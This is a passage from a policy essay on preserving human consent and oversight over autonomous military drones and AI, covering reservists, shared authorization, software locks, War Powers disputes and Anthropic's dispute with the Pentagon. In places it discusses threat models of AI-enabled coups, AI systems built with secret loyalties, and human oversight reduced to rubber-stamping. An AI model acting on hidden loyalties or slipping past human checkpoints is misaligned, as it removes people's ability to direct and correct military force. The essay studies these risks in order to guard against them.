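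A military would also lose very little by removing the rule once its drones no longer needed a crew. Unlike a tank that needs a driver to move, an autonomous drone would fly just as well without its operator, who would be there only because the law and the software required one.

### Shared authorization

Nuclear forces have long required more than one officer to act before a launch. Autonomous weapons could work similarly, with several people at different sites each holding part of the activation code. Forethought lists multi-party authorization but does not say who the parties should be or how many should have to agree.

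The number matters a lot. Suppose five people each hold part of the code. Each has a 95 percent chance of being reachable on any given day for a lawful order, and a 70 percent chance of obeying an unlawful one. These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the five decide independently.

If all five must agree, an unlawful order succeeds only 17 percent of the time, but a lawful one fails 23 percent of the time because someone can't be reached. If any three of the five are enough, a lawful order succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, but an unlawful one succeeds 84 percent of the time, which is worse than trusting one person. If four must agree, a lawful order succeeds 98 percent of the time and an unlawful one 53 percent.

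A general planning a coup would try to appoint officers loyal to him as the five code holders, and then even a rule that all five must agree would give little protection. The law would have to draw them from institutions he does not control, perhaps including a judge or someone chosen by Congress. That would make them hard to replace in a crisis, provided nobody can issue new codes without them.

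However well this works against a coup, it does not make a war public. Five people can approve an attack in secret, and nobody else has to leave a job. A system designed for nuclear weapons or drones would probably also keep the five people's names secret, so the public could not ask them why they agreed.

### Caps on machines that need nobody

Each of these designs fails if the government also owns enough machines that the design does not cover. The law could cap their number. In the drone example, it might allow only 500 drones that can operate for long without reservists, rather than the 3,000 that the regulars could maintain at first or the 30,000 they could maintain later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, mentions limits on AI autonomy in specific domains as one possible measure. It does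 not propose a number of drones or connect the limits to reservists.

The cap should be a fixed amount of force, for the reason shown by the example of the larger fleet. One large drone can do more damage than hundreds of small ones, so the law might measure force by the weight of explosive rather than the number of drones. As automation improved, the military would have to give up regular maintainers or repair machines to stay under the cap. It would resist, and Congress would have to keep insisting.

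A cap is designed to leave small operations unrestricted. A raid on one building would fall below almost any limit a government would accept, just as the Army could always deploy a few thousand regulars without calling up reservists.

### Physical work and software locks

A commander cannot attack with drones that nobody has fuelled, repaired or armed. But if the drones are ready to fly and are held back only by a software lock that requires a code, the people who control the software could remove the lock from all 10,000 drones with one update, perhaps in secret. Those people may also work for the person the lock is supposed to restrain.

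Engineers can make a lock harder to remove by building it into a chip that accepts only approved software. Suppose removing the lock means replacing a $2,000 part, which takes a technician three hours. Unlocking 10,000 drones would then cost $20 million and take 30,000 hours, or five weeks for 100 technicians working 60 hours a week. With these invented figures, the lock would stop a colonel from acting overnight, but a government with five weeks to prepare could still remove it.

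Physical dependence on people is hard to remove deliberately, but it can disappear unintentionally as machines improve, whereas a lock stays in place until somebody removes it. A lock can also be more selective. Geofencing might allow a drone to patrol abroad but prevent a commander from using it at home, which a mechanic who has already serviced the drone cannot do.

The two could support each other. A law might leave arming to reservists for as long as the work has to be done by hand, and require a review whenever automation cuts the number needed by, say, a fifth. The review would make Congress decide openly whether to replace the lost dependence on reservists with something else, but it would not stop the automation.

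### Consent to war

People who want to keep soldiers necessary usually fear a war the public never agreed to, a seizure of power, or machines that nobody properly directs. No single design will protect equally well against all three.

Democratic consent to war requires a force that needs many people and a visible order to call them up. The design that comes closest puts supply and arming units in the reserves and caps what the force can do without them. The reservists' departure is supposed to alert everyone else, so they do not need to understand the targeting software or have a right to refuse. But surveys and election studies suggest that Americans do not mind a reserve call-up very much, so even an exact copy of the Army's arrangement might publicize a war without doing much to restrain it.

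### Protection against a coup

A coup takes place at home and succeeds or fails quickly, often before the public understands what is happening. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. They also warn that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties.

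Forethought cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis as a recent example of why this cooperation matters. Several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Keeping mechanics in the reserves would do little in such a crisis, because the drones might already be armed. Shared authorization and limits on how much one person can command would help more, because plotters would have to win over other people at the moment they wanted to act. These people can be few as long as they are independent.

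A possibly simpler alternative is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls autonomous weapons that refuse orders a "non-starter", because armies want machines to act as extensions of their will. Forethought is more hopeful about building AI that follows the law, or at least does not help to overthrow the constitutional order. The disagreement is partly about how much the machines would have to judge. Few armies would accept a drone that could refuse an order mid-battle because it judged the attack disproportionate, but a ban on attacking the national parliament is narrower and easier to defend. Because that ban would exist only in software, it could supplement people who can refuse orders but should not replace them.

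### Human direction of AI

The third danger is that people remain formally in charge of military AI without directing it. A few well-placed people could prevent this if they understood what the system was doing and had time to stop it. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the U.S. National Defense University, proposes mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation and logs that auditors can examine. The military could use more autonomy when time was short but would have to involve people more when the risk was high. A Senate bill described in Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) would likewise require named decision-makers who can override the system, though regular officers could fill all these roles.

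*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) explains why it matters whether a person or a machine decides to fire, even if machines make fewer mistakes. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not require them to, so a soldier can spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. An autonomous weapon would use all the force the law allows. This is a good argument for giving an operator a real choice over each attack, but a reservist who loaded a drone the day before has no such choice.

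People who control weapons may also choose badly. *Ghost in the Machine* points out that human beings in liberal democracies decided, after careful thought, to firebomb Tokyo and drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Human direction makes mercy possible and gives the public someone to hold responsible, but it does not guarantee a humane decision.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks having those soldiers overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse its orders. AI could weaken states' dependence on their people without anyone planning it. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

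If that argument is right, a competent officer at every checkpoint would not be enough, because the state as a whole could still stop needing its citizens. Mass participation in the reserves would do more to keep the state dependent on them, but only for defense. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would still have less reason to listen to voters, including when they asked it to keep the reserve rule.

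History supports the argument only in part. Russia has needed many soldiers in Ukraine and has recruited them with money, through deception and from prisons, rather than by granting political rights. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens gain some bargaining power when the state depends on them, but how well they can use it depends heavily on whether they have courts, elections and a free press.

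### Objections and replies

All of these designs slow a military down, which could be disastrous against an enemy with autonomous weapons of its own. RAND's case for cheaper mobilization as a deterrent supports this objection. The best reply is to exempt weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, and to set the cap high enough for a force that can hold off an attack while reservists report. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that speed has its own dangers. Autonomy is most useful when communications fail and decisions must be fast, but the paper argues that current AI models are most dangerously fragile in those conditions. That supports keeping a person involved in each attack more than it supports waiting for a reserve unit. The objection remains serious for an ally that could fall within days.

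Keeping more people than a force needs would be fairly cheap at first. In the drone example, a law that kept 500 maintainers after automation had reduced the need to 50 would leave 450 people with little to do. At an illustrative $30,000 a year for each part-timer, they would cost $13.5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of 10,000 drones. But good mechanics would not stay long in jobs with no real work, and the American services already missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Forethought also concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that sacrifice little capability. A legislature should therefore choose work that still needs people, such as moving ammunition, and give it to reservists, who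 are cheaper in peacetime.

People can also be present without having any influence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls it "rubber-stamping" when an operator must approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day. In a twelve-hour shift, that leaves 43 seconds for each. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) finds that human oversight of military AI often meets the formal requirement but is undermined by incentives and people's tendency to trust the machine.

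A rule could set a minimum time for each decision. At ten minutes each, a thousand recommendations would take 14 people instead of one. The Center contrasts the modern operator with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a warning of an American missile attack and did not report it. Petrov had only one alarm to judge and enough time to doubt it. More time alone would not give an operator Petrov's independence of mind, but even an independent person can do little without time. This is less of a problem for physical work, because a reservist who loads explosives is necessary whether or not anyone consults her.

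Rivals who accept no such limits are the hardest problem. A 2024 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, argues that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping terrible weapons, and that governments do better at regulating weapons after both sides have them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries restrain themselves, the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

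Rivals may still have a common interest in some limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping human control of their forces, because the alternative is a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion. Rivals could agree to keep humans directing their forces, since no country wants to face an enemy's malfunctioning weapons. They are less likely to agree to make war depend on reserve call-ups. Russia would be glad if American presidents needed more people before they could fight, but it has no reason to accept the same limit.

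Some designs would also be easier to inspect than others. Inspectors could count launchers, depots and the people who work there, but a drone with a software lock looks the same as one without it. A country that could not verify its rival's restraint might still adopt a modest rule on its own, one that applied only to long wars abroad and had generous exemptions for defence. The United States has in effect done this for fifty years by keeping most of the Army's support units in the reserves, though its rivals had no obligation to do the same.

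## Laws that would require consent even when few people fight

Congress can pass laws that require a president to seek consent for a war, even one that doesn't need reservists. It did this in 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. But its members had just seen a war that used hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and presidents have since argued that the law's time limit does not cover attacks that put few Americans in danger.

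### What starts the sixty-day clock

Unless Congress has declared war, the U.S. Congress' *War Powers Resolution* (1973) requires the president to report to it within 48 hours of doing any of three things:

1. introducing armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly about to involve them;
2. sending them into a foreign country, its airspace or its waters while equipped for combat;
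3. substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

Only the first starts the 60-day period in which the president must get a declaration of war, a specific authorization or an extension from Congress. Otherwise he must stop the fighting, unless an armed attack on the United States has prevented Congress from meeting. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need them to withdraw safely. Congress therefore does not have to vote against a war to end it. The president also cannot treat a defence budget as consent unless it specifically authorizes the fighting.

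Most of these terms fit a force made up of people. Troops can be introduced into a country, increased in number and removed, but when a drone attacks and returns to its ship, there is nobody left in the country to remove. The extra 30 days protect soldiers during a withdrawal, so they have no purpose if no soldiers are there. The second trigger also exempts deployments that relate solely to supply, repair or training, so sending some of the reserve support units that the Abrams Doctrine depends on might require no report.

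The War Powers Resolution does not exclude machines. The armed forces use drones much as they use ships and aircraft, and nothing in the law limits "hostilities" to fighting that endangers Americans. But Congress did not define the term, which has left presidents' lawyers a great deal of room to interpret it.

### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 President Barack Obama committed American forces to an air campaign to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Qadhafi's forces. He reported it to Congress within 48 hours, and on 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and moved into a supporting role. American drones and aircraft were still striking targets when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 20 May.

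In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, gave four reasons why the Libya operation did not amount to hostilities of the kind that start the clock (*Libya and War Powers*, 2011). The mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest. The United States had suffered no casualties and had no troops on the ground. Koh added that the conclusion might have been different if any of these conditions had been missing.

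The second and third reasons depend heavily on where Americans are. The fourth depends partly on how much force the United States uses, since Koh compared Libya with the 1999 war over Kosovo, in which American forces dropped or fired more than 23,000 weapons. He also relied on a 1975 letter to Congress in which government lawyers defined hostilities as active exchanges of fire between American units and an enemy's. The law refers to introducing forces "into hostilities", and Koh took this to mean Congress was mainly worried about Americans sent into danger.

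Danger to Americans had not always started the clock either. Koh pointed out that Ronald Reagan's administration denied that the marines in Lebanon were in hostilities even after attacks had killed four of them. It also did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada, he noted, where nearly 20 Americans died. Koh cited these cases as precedents for reading the law flexibly, but they also suggest that presidents will read it narrowly no matter how many troops they send.

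The House committee report on the 1973 law gave Koh's critics strong evidence. It explained that the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because "hostilities" was somewhat broader and covered even a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. When Senator Richard Lugar asked whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya, Koh (2011) wrote in *Questions for the Record* that they were, for purposes of international law. If "hostilities" is the broader term, an armed conflict should qualify as hostilities.

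Koh answered that the report gave no clear direction on what either term meant, and that the same words can have different meanings in international and domestic law. This is possible, but it gives little weight to the drafters' own explanation. The law professor Robert Chesney also thought this was the weak point in the testimony (*Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, 2011).

### The boat strikes of 2025

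On 2 September 2025 the United States began killing people it accused of smuggling drugs by boat in the Caribbean, and later also in the Pacific. Donald Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ended on 3 November. By 2 November the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to the former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

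The strikes continued past the deadline. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025), a senior official told reporters that even at its broadest the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The military was mostly using drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. The official concluded that the operation did not "rise to the level of 'hostilities'".

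The official's reasoning goes further than Koh's, which relied on four conditions together, including that the United States used little force. It would let a president carry out any number of strikes, as long as the targets cannot shoot back. Alaska Native News' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue ‘Murder’ Spree* reports at least 250 deaths by the end of November 2026. If that figure is right, about three-quarters of the deaths came after the deadline.

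The government's full legal case may be stronger than an official's remarks to a newspaper, but the Justice Department has not published its written opinion on the strikes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for it, and on 30 September 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to show him the opinion so that he could decide whether to release it, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). Members of Congress had already read it, and one senator said it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

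Finucane replies that Congress passed the law partly in anger at Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to exclude air strikes. That example shows that the law covers bombing, but not whether it covers bombing that poses no risk to the attackers, because the crews over Cambodia could be shot down. His better argument is that the administration had told Congress it was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. The administration therefore has the same difficulty as Koh, without his other three conditions to support its case.

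Presidents have also reported attacks in which Americans faced almost no danger. Bill Clinton reported missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, and Trump himself reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, treats such reports as admissions that low-risk attacks are hostilities, but they are weaker evidence than that because presidents usually describe them as "consistent with" the law to avoid conceding that it binds them. Congress's later votes are better evidence. In 2019 it passed a resolution that counted refuelling other countries' aircraft for the war in Yemen as hostilities, and in 2020 it passed one that did the same for the drone strike that killed an Iranian general.

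### The Iran war and the missed deadline

The clock did not stop the 2026 war with Iran, even though Americans died in it. The fighting began on 28 February and paused with a ceasefire on 7 April. On 1 May, the deadline, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated". Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had suggested a ceasefire could pause or stop the clock, and that Democrats answered that the United States was still blockading Iran.

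In July Trump attacked Iran again and claimed this was a new conflict with its own 60-day clock, as Common Dreams' *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* reports. FCNL calls this kind of argument a "renewed clock", or "salami slicing".

Both houses had voted in June to end the war, but Trump had not signed their resolution and it lacked the force of law. The 1973 law lets Congress order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but most lawyers think *Chadha* invalidated that power. On 23 July the House again voted against the war, 214 to 208, but a similar measure failed in the Senate, 47 to 49. By then at least 18 American troops had died and more than 430 had been wounded, according to Common Dreams' *House Again Votes to Stop Trump’s Iran War*.

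A short attack may be over before the deadline matters. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) recounts that after Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against requiring its approval for further strikes.

### Proposals to count force instead of people

Congress could define hostilities by the use of lethal force, regardless of how many troops are involved. The National Security Powers Act, a bipartisan Senate bill first introduced in 2021, would count any lethal force used by or against American forces, including remote and intermittent attacks. It would shorten the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unapproved operations to 20 days and cut off money for any operation Congress had not approved by then. In the Iran war, the president missed the existing deadline with no automatic consequence, a problem the funding cut-off addresses.

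Congress can also limit its consent by target, method and date. In May 2026 Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman, proposed authorizing a blockade and the use of force against Iran's nuclear programme and imminent threats to American forces. His bill would have banned sustained ground combat and the seizure of territory, required a report every 30 days, and expired on 30 July, according to Jewish Insider's *Swing-district Republican introduces war authorization to limit Iran operations* (2026).

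In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Lucas Schleusener, a member of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that the legal authority for semi-autonomous lethal weapons expire every two years unless Congress renews it. He also proposes automatic public reports whenever the government uses force against civilian vessels. He bases this on Erik Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*, which found that participants in war games accepted more risk of escalation when the aircraft had no crew. But Schleusener notes that Lin-Greenberg also found that governments find it easier not to retaliate for a lost drone. Remote weapons may therefore produce more but milder conflicts, some of which will look too small to justify a vote.

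Suppose a president orders 120 days of drone attacks on a militia abroad, at five strikes a day, without sending anyone into the country. A hypothetical law based on personnel would require Congress to approve before more than 1,000 troops enter a country. Another, based on force, would require approval before the military carries out more than 50 strikes in a country in any twelve-month period. The table compares this campaign with a mission in which 5,000 soldiers guard a foreign port for six months and never fire.

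| Operation | Troops in the country | Strikes | Vote required by personnel rule | Vote required by force rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone campaign | 0 | 600 | Never | By day 11, before the 51st strike |
| Guarding a port | 5,000 | 0 | Before the 1,001st soldier arrives | Never |

Each rule misses one operation, so a legislature that wanted to cover both operations would need both rules. The count also needs to run over twelve months. If it restarted with each operation, the president could divide the 600 strikes into twelve ten-day campaigns of 50 and never need a vote.

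The right number is hard to choose. A limit of 50 strikes would have missed the boat campaign, which had reached 15 strikes by its sixty-day deadline, while a limit of 10 would require votes on some very small operations. A single strike might involve 500 drones, so counting munitions or the weight of explosive would be safer than counting strikes. Schleusener's rule about civilian vessels needs no number and would have applied from the first boat.

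A force-based rule is also harder for outsiders to check. People notice when reservists leave their town, but only the government knows how many missiles it has fired in a remote desert. Schleusener notes that after 2001, drone strikes moved between military and covert programmes, which report to different committees under different secrecy rules. A limit on the armed forces alone would give a president a reason to move drones to the CIA.

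Presidents would probably object that such numbers infringe their power as commander in chief, but government lawyers already use a rough version of this test. In 2011 the Justice Department reasoned that Obama did not need prior approval from Congress for Libya because the expected "nature, scope, and duration" of the operation did not amount to a war. A number would leave the president less room for interpretation, though Congress would have to exempt defence against an attack already under way.

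### "Defend the Guard" bills

Some state legislators have tried to require congressional consent through "Defend the Guard" bills. These would forbid a state to release its National Guard members for combat unless Congress has declared war or formally called up the militia for one of the Constitution's three stated purposes: enforcing federal law, suppressing insurrection or repelling invasion. Under the usual wording, a congressional authorization like the one for Iraq in 2002 might not be enough. New Hampshire's House narrowly passed such a bill in January 2024, but it did not become law, and no state appears to have enacted one since.

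Supporters argue that the Guard is still the states' militia, and that the Constitution does not list foreign wars among the reasons for calling it up. But Guard members also belong to a federal reserve force, which is why Minnesota's governor lost in *Perpich*. A state law that forbade what a valid federal order required would almost certainly lose in court for the same reason. The federal government could also withhold money and equipment from that state's Guard.

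Even a valid law of this kind would not have affected the boat strikes, because launching drones from Navy ships does not require a state to release any Guard members. Like other limits on call-ups, it might also encourage the Pentagon to rely less on the Guard.

### Human judgment under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. That version was still in force when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026. It requires that weapons be designed so commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

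The directive does not require a person to approve each target. An officer might exercise the required judgment by deciding where and for how long to use a weapon that selects its own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases.

The secretary of defense can change this policy without a vote because it is not a statute, but since the defense act for fiscal 2024 he has had to notify Congress. Volpi Hiebert (2026) reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to its use. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2026 bill would legally require named human decision-makers, and Schleusener wants a named person responsible for every lethal action by a remote or autonomous system, with the reasons recorded.

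Naming the person who approves each strike would help investigators establish who was responsible for a bad one, but it would not give the public a say in whether to fight. Suppose the military attacks 600 targets, and a different officer studies each one carefully before approving it. All 600 officers work for the president, none can decide whether the country should be at war, and their neighbours may never learn what they did. The campaign would meet the strictest rule on human control even if no one outside the executive branch had agreed to it.

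### Anthropic's terms of use

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit military AI through its contract by refusing to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its model Claude was then the only one of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. Volpi Hiebert writes that the company said it would keep refusing the use in weapons until its models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

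The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that Congress, the courts and the military's own rules should decide what soldiers may do, and that a commander in a crisis should not have to worry that a supplier might object. On 27 February it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the company from doing business with many military contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

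Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can veto military operations raises some of the same democratic objections as a general who limits a president's choices. But Anthropic was refusing to sell a particular service, as businesses are normally allowed to do, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Punishing the company as well may discourage other suppliers from setting their own limits.

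The terms were a very weak restraint on going to war because they covered certain uses of the technology, not the decision to fight. Volpi Hiebert cites press reports that Claude had helped with the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, and that American forces relied on it for attacks on Iran within hours of the designation. The Pentagon could not replace Claude overnight and gave itself six months to remove it, but it did not have to stop fighting in the meantime.

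It found one the same day, when it reached a deal with OpenAI, and xAI began supplying its Grok model too. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, a technical limit that its national security chief said would prevent the military from building them directly into weapons. The head of OpenAI's robotics team still resigned in protest. Other start-ups are working on AI that runs on the weapon itself.
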